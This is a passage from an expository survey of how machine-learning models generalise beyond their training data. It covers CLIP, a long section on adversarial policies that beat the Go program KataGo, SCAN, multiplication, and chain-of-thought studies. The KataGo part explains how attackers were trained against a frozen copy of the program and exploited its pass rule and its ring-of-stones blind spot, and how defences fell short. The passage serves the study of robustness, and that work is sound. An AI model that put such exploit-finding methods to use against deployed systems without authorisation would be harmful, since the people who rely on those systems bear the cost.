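Under some distribution shifts, a model's accuracy on familiar images does not reliably predict its accuracy on new ones. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a new hospital, which stained and photographed its samples differently. Among models that were right 95% of the time on the familiar slides, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%.

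### CLIP and the pictures it had seen

The first model to rise far above the line was CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues describe it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million pictures with captions from the internet and trained two networks together, one for pictures and one for text, so that a picture and its own caption produced similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish" and picks the closest. It therefore needs no labelled ImageNet examples. Radford and colleagues compared it with ResNet-101, an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same score on the original test:

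| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New ImageNet test | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches of ImageNet categories | 25.2% | 60.2% |

The formula above predicts 64.4% on the new ImageNet test for both ResNet-101 and CLIP. ResNet-101 scored almost exactly that, while CLIP scored nearly 6 points higher, which is its effective robustness. On ObjectNet, CLIP closed most of the gap that had barely changed since 2012. Fitting a final layer to ImageNet's own training pictures raised CLIP's ImageNet score by 9 points but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted tests.

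CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so it wasn't clear which of them had made it more robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, tested the effects of the captions and the pictures separately. They recovered the original Flickr text for more than 400,000 ImageNet training photographs and trained a model on them using CLIP's method. It was no more robust than an ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs. They also trained a model without language on a large, varied collection of pictures from Flickr, and it was about as robust as one trained using CLIP's method. The variety of the pictures mattered, and the captions added little beyond making it possible to collect so many.

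CLIP may also have done well on sketches because it had trained on sketches, in which case the tests were no longer outside its training distribution. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* OpenAI had not released CLIP's training data, so they used LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures. For each test picture, they removed every LAION picture that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training picture was. A model trained on the remaining pictures lost accuracy on some tests, but overall it was still far more robust than ImageNet classifiers. So near-copies of the test pictures could not explain most of CLIP's success.

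But removing the sketches most similar to the test images still leaves many other sketches in the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), several of the same researchers removed whole styles. They trained one model only on natural photographs, with no drawings, paintings or other renditions. It did much worse on renditions than models trained on an equal number of mixed pictures. The researchers concluded that training on web-scale data creates an illusion of generalising to new styles.

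"Illusion" seems a little strong, since the 2023 experiment shows that CLIP handles sketches unlike any it has seen. It apparently needs to see some sketches to learn what they are like in general. That may be enough for someone who wants a working classifier, because the web contains most styles of picture. It is less reassuring for images from a new hospital's scanner, which may not be on the web at all.

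### Newer models and predicting failure

The old tests are now much less difficult, and web-scale data is only part of the reason. In Anzaku and colleagues' comparison, four networks scored less than a point lower on the new ImageNet test than on the original, even by a stricter measure that checks every valid label. All four belong to the VOLO family and were trained only on ImageNet's pictures, but with labels for each patch of a picture as well as for the whole.

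Most models still had trouble recognising objects in unusual poses in 2024. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tested people and AI models on computer-generated objects, shown upright and rotated. People recognised the rotated objects well if they had time to look. Most of the image networks did much worse, as did most of the large models that handle both pictures and text, though Google's Gemini was an exception. When people had only a brief glimpse, they did about as badly as the networks. The researchers picked half of the rotated pictures because one network failed on them, which could exaggerate the difference, so they also compared people and networks on the other half alone.

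Models that take both pictures and text have shown a different weakness. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and asked leading models to count features such as the stripes. The models averaged about 17% accuracy and usually gave the number for the familiar version. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so this figure may be out of date. Still, it suggests that training on a great many pictures can itself teach models the shortcut of giving the usual answer, which is nearly always right.

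An image classifier's ordinary test score can be a poor guide to how well it will handle new kinds of photographs. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, a poster for a 2026 conference, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues compared two published sets of weights for each of 20 network designs. The newer set always has the higher ImageNet score. They tested both sets on nine other image collections, such as flowers and aircraft, after training a new final layer for each. The set with the higher ImageNet score did better only 37% of the time.

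Chou and colleagues made better predictions from the numbers inside each network. The numbers for pictures of one category form a cloud of points, and networks whose clouds had fewer dimensions tended to transfer worse. (One sentence on the poster states the opposite, but its plots and discussion support this direction.) Their prediction was right 73% of the time, compared with 37% for choosing the higher ImageNet score, but always choosing the lower score would have been right about 63% of the time. They also tested how well networks learn new categories, so a hospital can't use the result to judge whether an existing classifier will work on its scans.

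Unlabelled pictures from the new setting offer a more direct check. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) ran pairs of classifiers on the same pictures and counted how often they gave the same answer, which requires no correct labels. When the classifiers' accuracy on new pictures, plotted against their accuracy on old ones, formed a line, their agreement formed nearly the same line, so the researchers could use agreement to estimate accuracy in the new setting without labels from it. When accuracy formed no clear line, agreement usually didn't either. A hospital could therefore run several classifiers on its own unlabelled scans and not rely on the estimate if their agreement showed no line.

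## KataGo, a superhuman Go program that can be beaten

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, at least in ordinary games. It trains on games it plays against itself, whereas image classifiers learn from photographs that people have collected and labelled. Even though KataGo makes its own training data, it can still face positions unlike those it trained on.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them.

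### Learning from its own games

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how KataGo learns from self-play guided by search. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses both to look ahead. It follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, has the network evaluate that position, and starts again from the top. Each pass is called a visit. When it is KataGo's turn in a line, the search follows the move with the highest value of

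average estimate + α × move probability × √N / (1 + n)

The average estimate covers the positions already examined after that move. N is the number of visits so far to all available moves, n is the number to this move, and α sets how much the search explores. Suppose α is 1 and there have been 100 visits. Move A has an average estimate of 0.55, a probability of 0.6 and 80 visits, so it scores 0.55 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.62. Move B has an average estimate of 0.50, a probability of 0.3 and 19 visits, so it scores 0.50 + 0.3 × 10/20 = 0.65. The search tries B next, even though A looks better so far. On the opponent's turns, it chooses moves the same way but scores them from the opponent's side. After the search, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

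After each self-play game, training moves the network's probabilities towards the moves the search preferred and its estimates towards the actual result. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network improves, which improves the next search.

KataGo's training distribution is therefore the positions that arise when two copies of the same program play each other, plus some that its developer later added by hand. Each copy should take advantage of the other's mistakes, and idealised versions of self-play provably arrive at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But in practice, if the network wrongly rates some kind of group as safe, neither copy is likely to attack it, so the error may never lead to a loss.

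### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such errors by training a second program to beat KataGo. Their target was the strongest well-tested KataGo network of the time, which had trained on about 57 million games. They estimated that it played like a weak professional without search and better than any person with more than 128 search visits per move.

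The attacker started with random weights and played against a copy of KataGo whose weights stayed fixed. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The researchers also changed the attacker's search to predict KataGo's replies using KataGo's own network. The attacker could then look for positions where KataGo would reply badly, even if a good reply existed. As the attacker improved, it faced stronger KataGo networks, and then KataGo with more search. The attacker could give KataGo's network any position and see the output, but it had no access to the weights.

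A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first successful attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it had trained with. In a sample of 250 games without search, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won 1.2% of them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the positions were very different from those in self-play. They stopped this attack with a hand-written restriction on passing, then trained a new attacker against the restricted program.

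The new attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original, unrestricted KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a clearly superhuman setting. Training the attacker took about a million games and 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

### The ring of stones

The second attacker wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. It places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the group inside, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

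In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's network put its chance of winning above 90% before move 10. The attacker began the inner group at move 20 and started surrounding the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In a typical loss, the network's estimate stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

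Wu's explanation is that information about liberties passes from stone to stone through the network, which cannot detect when that information has gone all the way around a ring. The network then counts the same liberties several times, so a ring with six liberties might look as safe as a group with eighteen.

To test whether the ring itself mattered, the researchers broke it by changing one or two stones, without affecting the best moves or the safety of any group. Many KataGo networks then evaluated the position very differently. Something about the closed ring causes the error, though this doesn't prove that the network counts liberties twice.

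Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the plan from the attacker's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when they used 100,000 visits per move.

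### A novice that beats a champion

The attacker itself plays Go badly. Wang and colleagues ran it on the KGS server for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, a beginner, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The attacker may have been at some disadvantage because its search predicted people's moves as if they were KataGo's, but the researchers doubt that this explains much of its weakness.

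Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength, don't fit this result well. They put all players on one scale, on which a player who wins a share p of games against another should be rated 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points higher. By that formula, a 97.3% win rate puts the attacker about 620 points above KataGo. The researchers estimated that KataGo was already more than 600 points above the best human player at 512 visits, and it is stronger at 4,096. The attacker should therefore be more than 1,200 points above the best human player, but it loses to beginners.

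Elo still works well for players who win by playing good Go, including ordinary programs and people. It fails for the attacker, whose wins depend on a fault in one kind of opponent. At one stage of its training, the attacker did better against strong KataGo networks than against a much weaker early one. Pelrine's analysis suggests that the early network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of them happened to save it.

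### Attempts to repair the fault

KataGo's developer had fixed earlier weaknesses by hand. For example, KataGo and similar programs had trouble with ladders, long forced chases across the board that beginners learn early, so he added a separate routine that works out how they end. He tried to fix the ring weakness through training instead. From December 2022, about 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where the ring attack was under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. After this training, the original attacker won almost no games.

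Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each:

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move by defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
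| | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | 4,096 | 59% |
| | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo lets the opponent capture two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The developer added examples of both December attacks to the training data. By May 2024, the gift attack no longer won at 512 visits, and the earlier ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. A new attacker then won with a larger ring.

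For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo to resist an attacker and training the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, the defended program beat nearly all the earlier attackers but still lost to new ones. A separately trained attacker, using 5% of the program's training compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the undefended starting version won 66% of its games against the final one.

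The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network, which reads the board by combining small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If the problem came from reading the board piece by piece, this should have helped. The new program reached roughly the level of top professionals, but it still lost to rings. Even the original attacker, which had never faced it before, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. This makes self-play a more likely cause, although a different or much larger network might still do better. The attacker behind the 78% in the table had used more than four times as much training compute as the defended program, counting the training of the earlier attacker it was built from.

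The rarity of rings in the training data is only part of the explanation. KataGo learned to handle the rings it trained on, but it generalised poorly to others that a person would defend against in the same way. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, KataGo's developer points out that the number of possible ring fights is combinatorially large, so it matters little which variant an attacker finds. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

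The 2024 tests did not include the larger KataGo networks that began to appear in May of that year. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still gives KataGo's exploitability as an example of the flaws in self-taught programs, but it cites earlier papers for this. There is therefore evidence that the fault survived about a year and a half of repairs, but less evidence about the newest networks.

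### Average play and worst-case play

KataGo shows that a system can be superhuman on average and still make gross errors in rare positions. Tseng and colleagues suggest calling a program "human-robust" if there is never a point at which an ordinarily skilled person could take over and reliably get a much better result. KataGo fails this test because almost any amateur could defend against these attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring.

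The fault probably matters very little to someone who uses KataGo to study ordinary games, because these positions hardly ever come up unless someone is trying to create them. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the fault before. Finding it took a fixed copy of the program and about a million games, but exploiting it doesn't require that much access. Other people have since used the ring attack by hand against several top programs, including some whose weights are not public.

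People have exploitable blind spots too, and a fair comparison would have to allow for the fact that nobody can freeze a professional player and practise against them a million times. A professional who lost to the ring once would also presumably learn from it, while KataGo's weights stay the same from game to game. The fault is still surprising because it involves a basic skill that KataGo otherwise has at a superhuman level.

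The best argument against drawing broad conclusions from this case is that KataGo is harder to beat when it searches more. The original attacker's win rate fell from 97% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Part of the drop may be due to the attacker's own search, which treated KataGo as if it did not look ahead. But more search also improved KataGo's moves. In ten positions from games it had lost to an earlier version of the attacker, KataGo found a winning move in none at 1,600 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000.

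Search can correct a bad estimate if it extends far enough ahead to include the capture. The attacker partly countered this by setting deeper traps. In games it won against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 for the earlier attacker at 1,600 visits. Ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and gave it a billion visits on each, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

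## Small transformers tested on new combinations and longer problems

It is hard to tell which of KataGo's many millions of self-play positions resemble a given ring, and outsiders cannot see the training data of commercial language models. Some researchers therefore invent a small artificial language, generate every example themselves and train a model on nothing else. They then know exactly what the model was trained on, and can leave one word, one combination of operations or every problem above a certain length out of the training data.

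Most of these experiments test either compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, or length generalisation, the ability to handle problems that need more steps than any in training. The models are mostly transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, which can draw directly on every earlier word when predicting the next one. The best-known test, however, was first run on recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry forward a running summary.

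### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a set of 20,910 commands called SCAN. The commands use 13 words, and each has exactly one correct sequence of actions:

| Command | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

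They tried 180 network designs on several ways of dividing the commands between training and testing. These are the scores of the best design in each case:

| Training commands | Test commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
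| "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

On the random test, a network trained on just 4% of the commands still got about 93% of the rest right. But a network that had learned "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", and had seen "jump" thousands of times, could not carry out "jump twice".

"Turn left" was easier because its action also appears in the answers to other commands. The answer to "walk left" is LTURN WALK, so the network saw LTURN in many combinations, but it saw JUMP only as the answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni also looked at the numbers the network computed for each command. Those for "run" were close to those for "look" and "walk", while those for "jump" were not close to those for any other command. When they added 8 longer "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones reached 38.3%, and with 32 it reached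 88.4%. A learner with the rule "x twice means x x" wouldn't need 32 examples. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes such networks as generalising in a fuzzy way, by similarity. Even with "turn left", one network got "jump right and turn left twice" right but failed on "jump right and turn left".

The networks did poorly on the length test partly because they stopped too early. Forcing them to produce the right number of actions raised the best score from 20.8% to 60.2%.

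Machine learning is only expected to work well when training and test data come from the same distribution, so these results may not be surprising. Lake and Baroni reply that the training commands contained enough evidence to work out what "twice" and "and" do, but they concede that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. A person who expects "jump" to behave like "walk" is also making an assumption, based on already knowing a language.

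*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) cites work in which convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring words, did somewhat better than recurrent ones but made errors that followed no clear rule. According to *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021), several specialised methods had solved SCAN by then, but it was still hard for conventional networks.

### Training on many small grammars

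Six years after SCAN, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) introduced a training method called meta-learning for compositionality. The method trains a network on a changing stream of small tasks. In one task "zup" might mean JUMP and "blick" might mean "do it twice", and in the next the same words mean something else. In each task, the network gets a few worked examples and has to carry out a new combination. Memorising the meaning of "zup" doesn't help with the next task, so the network does better by working out what each word means from the examples and then combining the words.

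Lake and Baroni compared people with machines in experiments and concluded that networks trained for this skill can be as systematic as people. A follow-up, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, trained a network on related tasks in the same way. The network combined parts as people had in a recent study, even where ordinary training failed. Large language models showed the same ability when given the examples in their prompt, though nobody had trained them specifically for it. One suggested explanation is that ordinary text already contains many small tasks of this kind, such as when a manual defines a term and then uses it in new sentences.

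The remedy also changes what counts as outside the training data. A new word is unfamiliar, but the network has been trained to work out new words from examples. So networks can evidently learn to compose, but training on a single grammar does little to encourage this.

### Multiplication from familiar fragments

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied problems with many steps, such as multiplying long numbers. They used GPT-3, which was neither small nor trained from scratch, but they controlled the data for its further training. Take 7 × 49:

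1. 7 × 9 = 63, so write 3 and carry 6.
2. 7 × 4 = 28.
3. 28 + 6 = 34.
4. Put 34 in front of the 3, which gives 343.

Each of these results, together with the numbers that went into it, is a fragment that may also occur in other problems. A model that has often seen 7 × 9 worked out and 6 carried into 28 can put the answer together without any general method. For each test problem, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the fragments in the model's working had appeared in its training data, and found that they had appeared much more often when the final answer was right. In a longer problem, the later results depend on so many digits that no training example is likely to contain the same fragment.

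After further training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The same thing happened when it was trained on step-by-step solutions, and when a $50,000 training run continued long after accuracy on familiar sizes had stopped improving.

Some digits of a product can be worked out without the full method. The last digit of 4,327 × 58 must be 6, because 7 × 8 = 56, and the first digits of the two numbers give a good guess at the first digit of the product. A model can learn these patterns and seem almost able to multiply. When the researchers tested four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working.

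### How errors compound

There is also a problem that has nothing to do with which fragments are familiar. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To solve 100-step problems correctly 90% of the time, a model needs an error rate of about 0.1% per step. At that rate, it would solve 1,000-step problems correctly only 37% of the time.

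Dziri and colleagues allow for some luck. Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability c. If s is the chance of being on track after one step, the chance after the next is

(1 − ε) × s + c × (1 − s)

Over many steps this settles at c / (c + ε). With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.001, that is 9%. Dziri and colleagues argue that c is normally tiny, because a wrong intermediate number rarely leads to the right answer by chance. They conclude that language models will fail at long enough problems.

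The conclusion depends heavily on c. If a model reread its working and repaired a tenth of its errors at every step, c would be 0.1 and the formula's result would settle at 91%. So the argument applies to models that cannot find their own mistakes, which may have been true of the models of 2023. Dziri and colleagues recommend methods that let a model revise its output. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, though long tasks still require very low error rates or some way of catching errors.

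### Chains of thought on an artificial alphabet

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing out steps lets a model handle new combinations. They trained models from scratch so that no test problem could have appeared in the training data. Their artificial language has two main operations on short strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model must write the intermediate string before the answer.

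| Test problems | Steps and answer all correct |
|---|---|
| Same pairs of operations as in training | 100% |
| New pair, with both operations familiar | 0.01% |
| Pair that includes an unfamiliar operation | 0% |
| Only unfamiliar operations | 0% |

In two experiments, the model usually got either the intermediate step or the answer right but not both, so its written work was not sound reasoning. In the first, the training data included every pair of operations except moving the first letter twice. On that pair, the model always wrote the intermediate step correctly but almost never got the answer, apparently because it finished the problem like a similar pair from training. In the second, the model learned to change the letters and then move the first one, but was tested on the reverse order. Its answers were always right even though its intermediate steps were always wrong. The order doesn't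 affect the result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way), so the model could follow its old routine and still finish correctly.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the length of the problems and the format of the questions. They report that chains of thought became less reliable as any of these differed more from the training data, and they call such reasoning "a brittle mirage".

The models that the researchers trained from scratch ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion weights, so only some were toy models. The researchers also gave further training to two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, and report the same overall pattern.

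The narrow training data seem a more serious limitation than the size of the models. With two operations there are only four pairs, and a model can learn three of them as separate routines because its training does not reward splitting them into parts. The failure was also easy to fix, since mixing in a very small share of the missing problems, about 0.015%, was generally enough for the model to learn them quickly. The experiment is good evidence that writing out steps does not by itself make a model compose them, but weak evidence about models that were trained on a great many combinations.

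Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on error that grows with the distance between the training and test distributions. As with the bound for the spam filter, the actual error can be lower.

### When known steps do combine

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) gives conditions under which a chain of thought should succeed on a new combination of steps. It assumes the model was trained on the single steps but never on the whole task. For example, the model might have learned to translate English to French and French to German, but never English to German.

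Their bound uses the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct word, averaged over the words in a step and capped at some maximum B. If the task has T steps and each step is k words long, then

loss on the final answer ≤ (B × k / log 2) × (sum of the losses on the T steps)

The model writes the word to which it assigns the highest probability. If that word is wrong, the correct word had a probability of at most one half, so its loss was at least log 2, or about 0.69. A step of k words that contains a mistake therefore has an average loss of at least 0.69 / k. If the typical loss on a step is far below this, mistakes must be rare. If every earlier step is right, the last step is as familiar as the others.

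The right-hand side depends only on single steps, which the model has practised, so the guarantee holds even when the whole task is new. But the sum generally grows with the number of steps. If each step goes wrong 1% of the time, a nine-step task goes wrong at most 9% of the time, but for 100 steps the limit is 100%. Liang and colleagues construct a task in which the error does grow this way, so their theory does not remove the compounding problem. The extra error from limited data grows more slowly, with the square root of T, as long as the number of examples per step stays the same. This is because one model handles all the steps, so examples of one step help with the others.

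The guarantee requires each step to resemble those in training, and a mismatch adds a term to the bound for every step. The text the model has written so far must also contain everything needed for the next step.

To test this, the researchers used Qwen3-4B, an existing language model with about 4 billion weights, and five operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing a string or duplicating its symbols. The columns show accuracy on problems of different lengths:

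| Training | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, with chain of thought | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three-step problems, with chain of thought | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three-step problems, answer only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Chain of thought clearly helps, but accuracy in the second row falls more than compounding errors would explain. A nine-step problem is three times as long as a three-step one, so if each step were equally hard, accuracy would be 0.993 cubed, or about 98%. It is 79%, so the individual steps must have become harder too. One likely reason is that a nine-step problem starts with a longer list of operations than any in the training data, which makes even the first step unfamiliar.

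Liang and colleagues also ran a test similar to SCAN's "jump" test. In training, they showed one operation only by itself, never in longer problems. Accuracy on nine-step problems was still between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. This is far better than the 1.2% on SCAN's test, but Qwen3-4B had already been trained on a huge amount of text, which surely included the idea of reversing a list. The experiment is more realistic than SCAN because it uses an existing model, but less clean because the model's exact training data isn't known.

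In a variation, the model no longer had to write down which operations remained and what they applied to. Average accuracy at seven steps fell from 85% to 68%, as one would expect if each step needs a complete record.

### Why a model may do better if it sees less

A complete record of the working can also do harm. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare ordinary chains of thought with recursive language models, which solve each part of a problem in a separate text. For example, a model might have to evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of every result. An ordinary model writes all the working in one growing text. A recursive model opens a new text for the inner expression, square(double(2)), and then another for double(2), which returns only 4. The model then squares 4 to get 16, returns the last digit, 6,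 to the first text, and adds 1 there to get 7. The text in which it squares 4 doesn't include the addition.

Yang and colleagues trained two small transformers of the same design on the same worked expressions. They differed only in how much of the working they could see at each step. Lengths in the table are relative to the limit in training, which was 595 symbols of working:

| Length of working | Recursive model | Ordinary chain of thought |
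|---|---|---|
| Half the limit to the limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Since the answer is a single digit, 10% is about what guessing would achieve.

The ordinary model could have learned the right method, since Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer with a few extra layers can pick out the relevant part of the full text and ignore the rest. Their explanation is that training favours the simplest rule that fits the examples, and a longer text offers more simple rules that happen to fit. They illustrate this with strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones. Among all strings of up to four characters, only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept 01 and 0011" fits these examples and may be simpler than counting, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

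Such shortcuts do harm only when new problems differ from the training problems. When the problems are similar, letting a model consider more rules than it needs also does little harm, because the number of examples required in the usual guarantee depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. A million times as many candidates adds only about 20 to the base-2 logarithm, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

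Suppose training finds a rule that reads the full text and is simpler than every rule that fits the training data while reading only the current part of the problem. According to the theory, the model must then get some part wrong when it appears alone, even though it handles that part correctly inside a training example. If the rule got every part right on its own, it would itself be a rule that needs only the current part, so it couldn't be simpler than all of them.

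To test whether models use such shortcuts, the researchers planted some. In one set of training problems, a number from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer, but in the test problems it no longer did. The ordinary model still gave that number 92.7% of the time and was right 7.0% of the time. It relied on a misleading cue, as in the example of the cow on grass. The researchers could hide the cue from the recursive model, which was right 87.3% of the time. Across six planted shortcuts, the ordinary model scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the recursive model between 86.0% and 99.7%.

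Isolation guarantees that a part the model has learned to solve gets the same answer whatever surrounds it, but not that the model can solve new parts. This seems to be why the recursive model did worse on the longest problems, where some individual parts were longer than any in training. The training examples also showed the model how to divide each expression, but many real tasks have no such obvious division.

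Ordinary chains of thought did much better in Liang and colleagues' experiment, where the test problems had up to three times as many steps as the training problems. This may be because the model was larger and pretrained. It may also be because each line of working restated the current string and the remaining operations, so the right rule for writing the next line depended only on the latest one.

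### Practice in abstract reasoning

If models can learn to combine steps, practising reasoning on artificial problems might improve their reasoning about ordinary ones. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, tried this with two existing models of about 8 billion weights each. They used problems with almost no real-world content:

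- For deduction, which derives conclusions from given rules, the model had to find values that make a logical formula true.
- For induction, which finds a rule behind examples, it had to continue a sequence of numbers.
- For abduction, which looks for the most plausible explanation, it had to work back from a goal to the facts that would make it true.

The smaller models trained on solutions that two larger models wrote out. The tests then included detective puzzles and judging whether claims from Twitter and Wikipedia were true. Scores rose by up to 14.6 points. Training on deduction transferred best and training on abduction least, but the differences on these realistic tasks were small. For one model, the best averages after the three kinds of training were 70.1%, 69.5% and 69.3%.

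It is less clear that the models learned logic. The students with the best averages on the realistic tasks were trained on solutions from a teacher model that solved only 33% of the deduction problems itself, and Cao and colleagues did not remove its wrong solutions. The students may have learned a useful way to lay out an argument, whether or not the argument was sound. On the artificial problems, where soundness matters more, training on the same teacher's solutions lowered one student's scores in 43 of 48 comparisons.

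*Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a skill closer to the one SCAN tests. One model is given a few solved examples, but not the new question, and writes a general rule and a procedure. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, applies them to the question. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model mainly for how much its rule improves the second model's answers.

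With Qwen3-4B in both roles, accuracy on tasks held out of this training was 63.0%, compared with 53.3% when the untrained model simply got the examples in its prompt. Asking the untrained model to write a rule first lowered its accuracy to 38.3%, so the gain came from practice at finding rules rather than from the instruction to look for one. In a separate comparison, the trained rule-writer scored 62%, while an untrained one eight times its size scored 57%. However, the tasks came from a public collection older than Qwen3, so the model's original training may have included some of them.

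## Language models given altered versions of familiar problems

The training data of commercial language models is secret, so researchers often test a model on unfamiliar problems by taking a task it does well and changing a detail. The altered task needs the same reasoning but is much rarer in ordinary text. A model that has learned a general method should score about the same on both versions, while one that relies on having seen similar problems should score lower on the altered version.

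Addition in base 9 is a simple example. In base 10, 34 + 28 starts with 4 + 8 = 12, so one writes 2 and carries 1, and the answer is 62. In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 4 + 8 makes one nine with 3 left over. One writes 3 and carries 1, and the answer is 63. The procedure is otherwise the same, but nearly all the sums on the internet are in base 10.

### Early results

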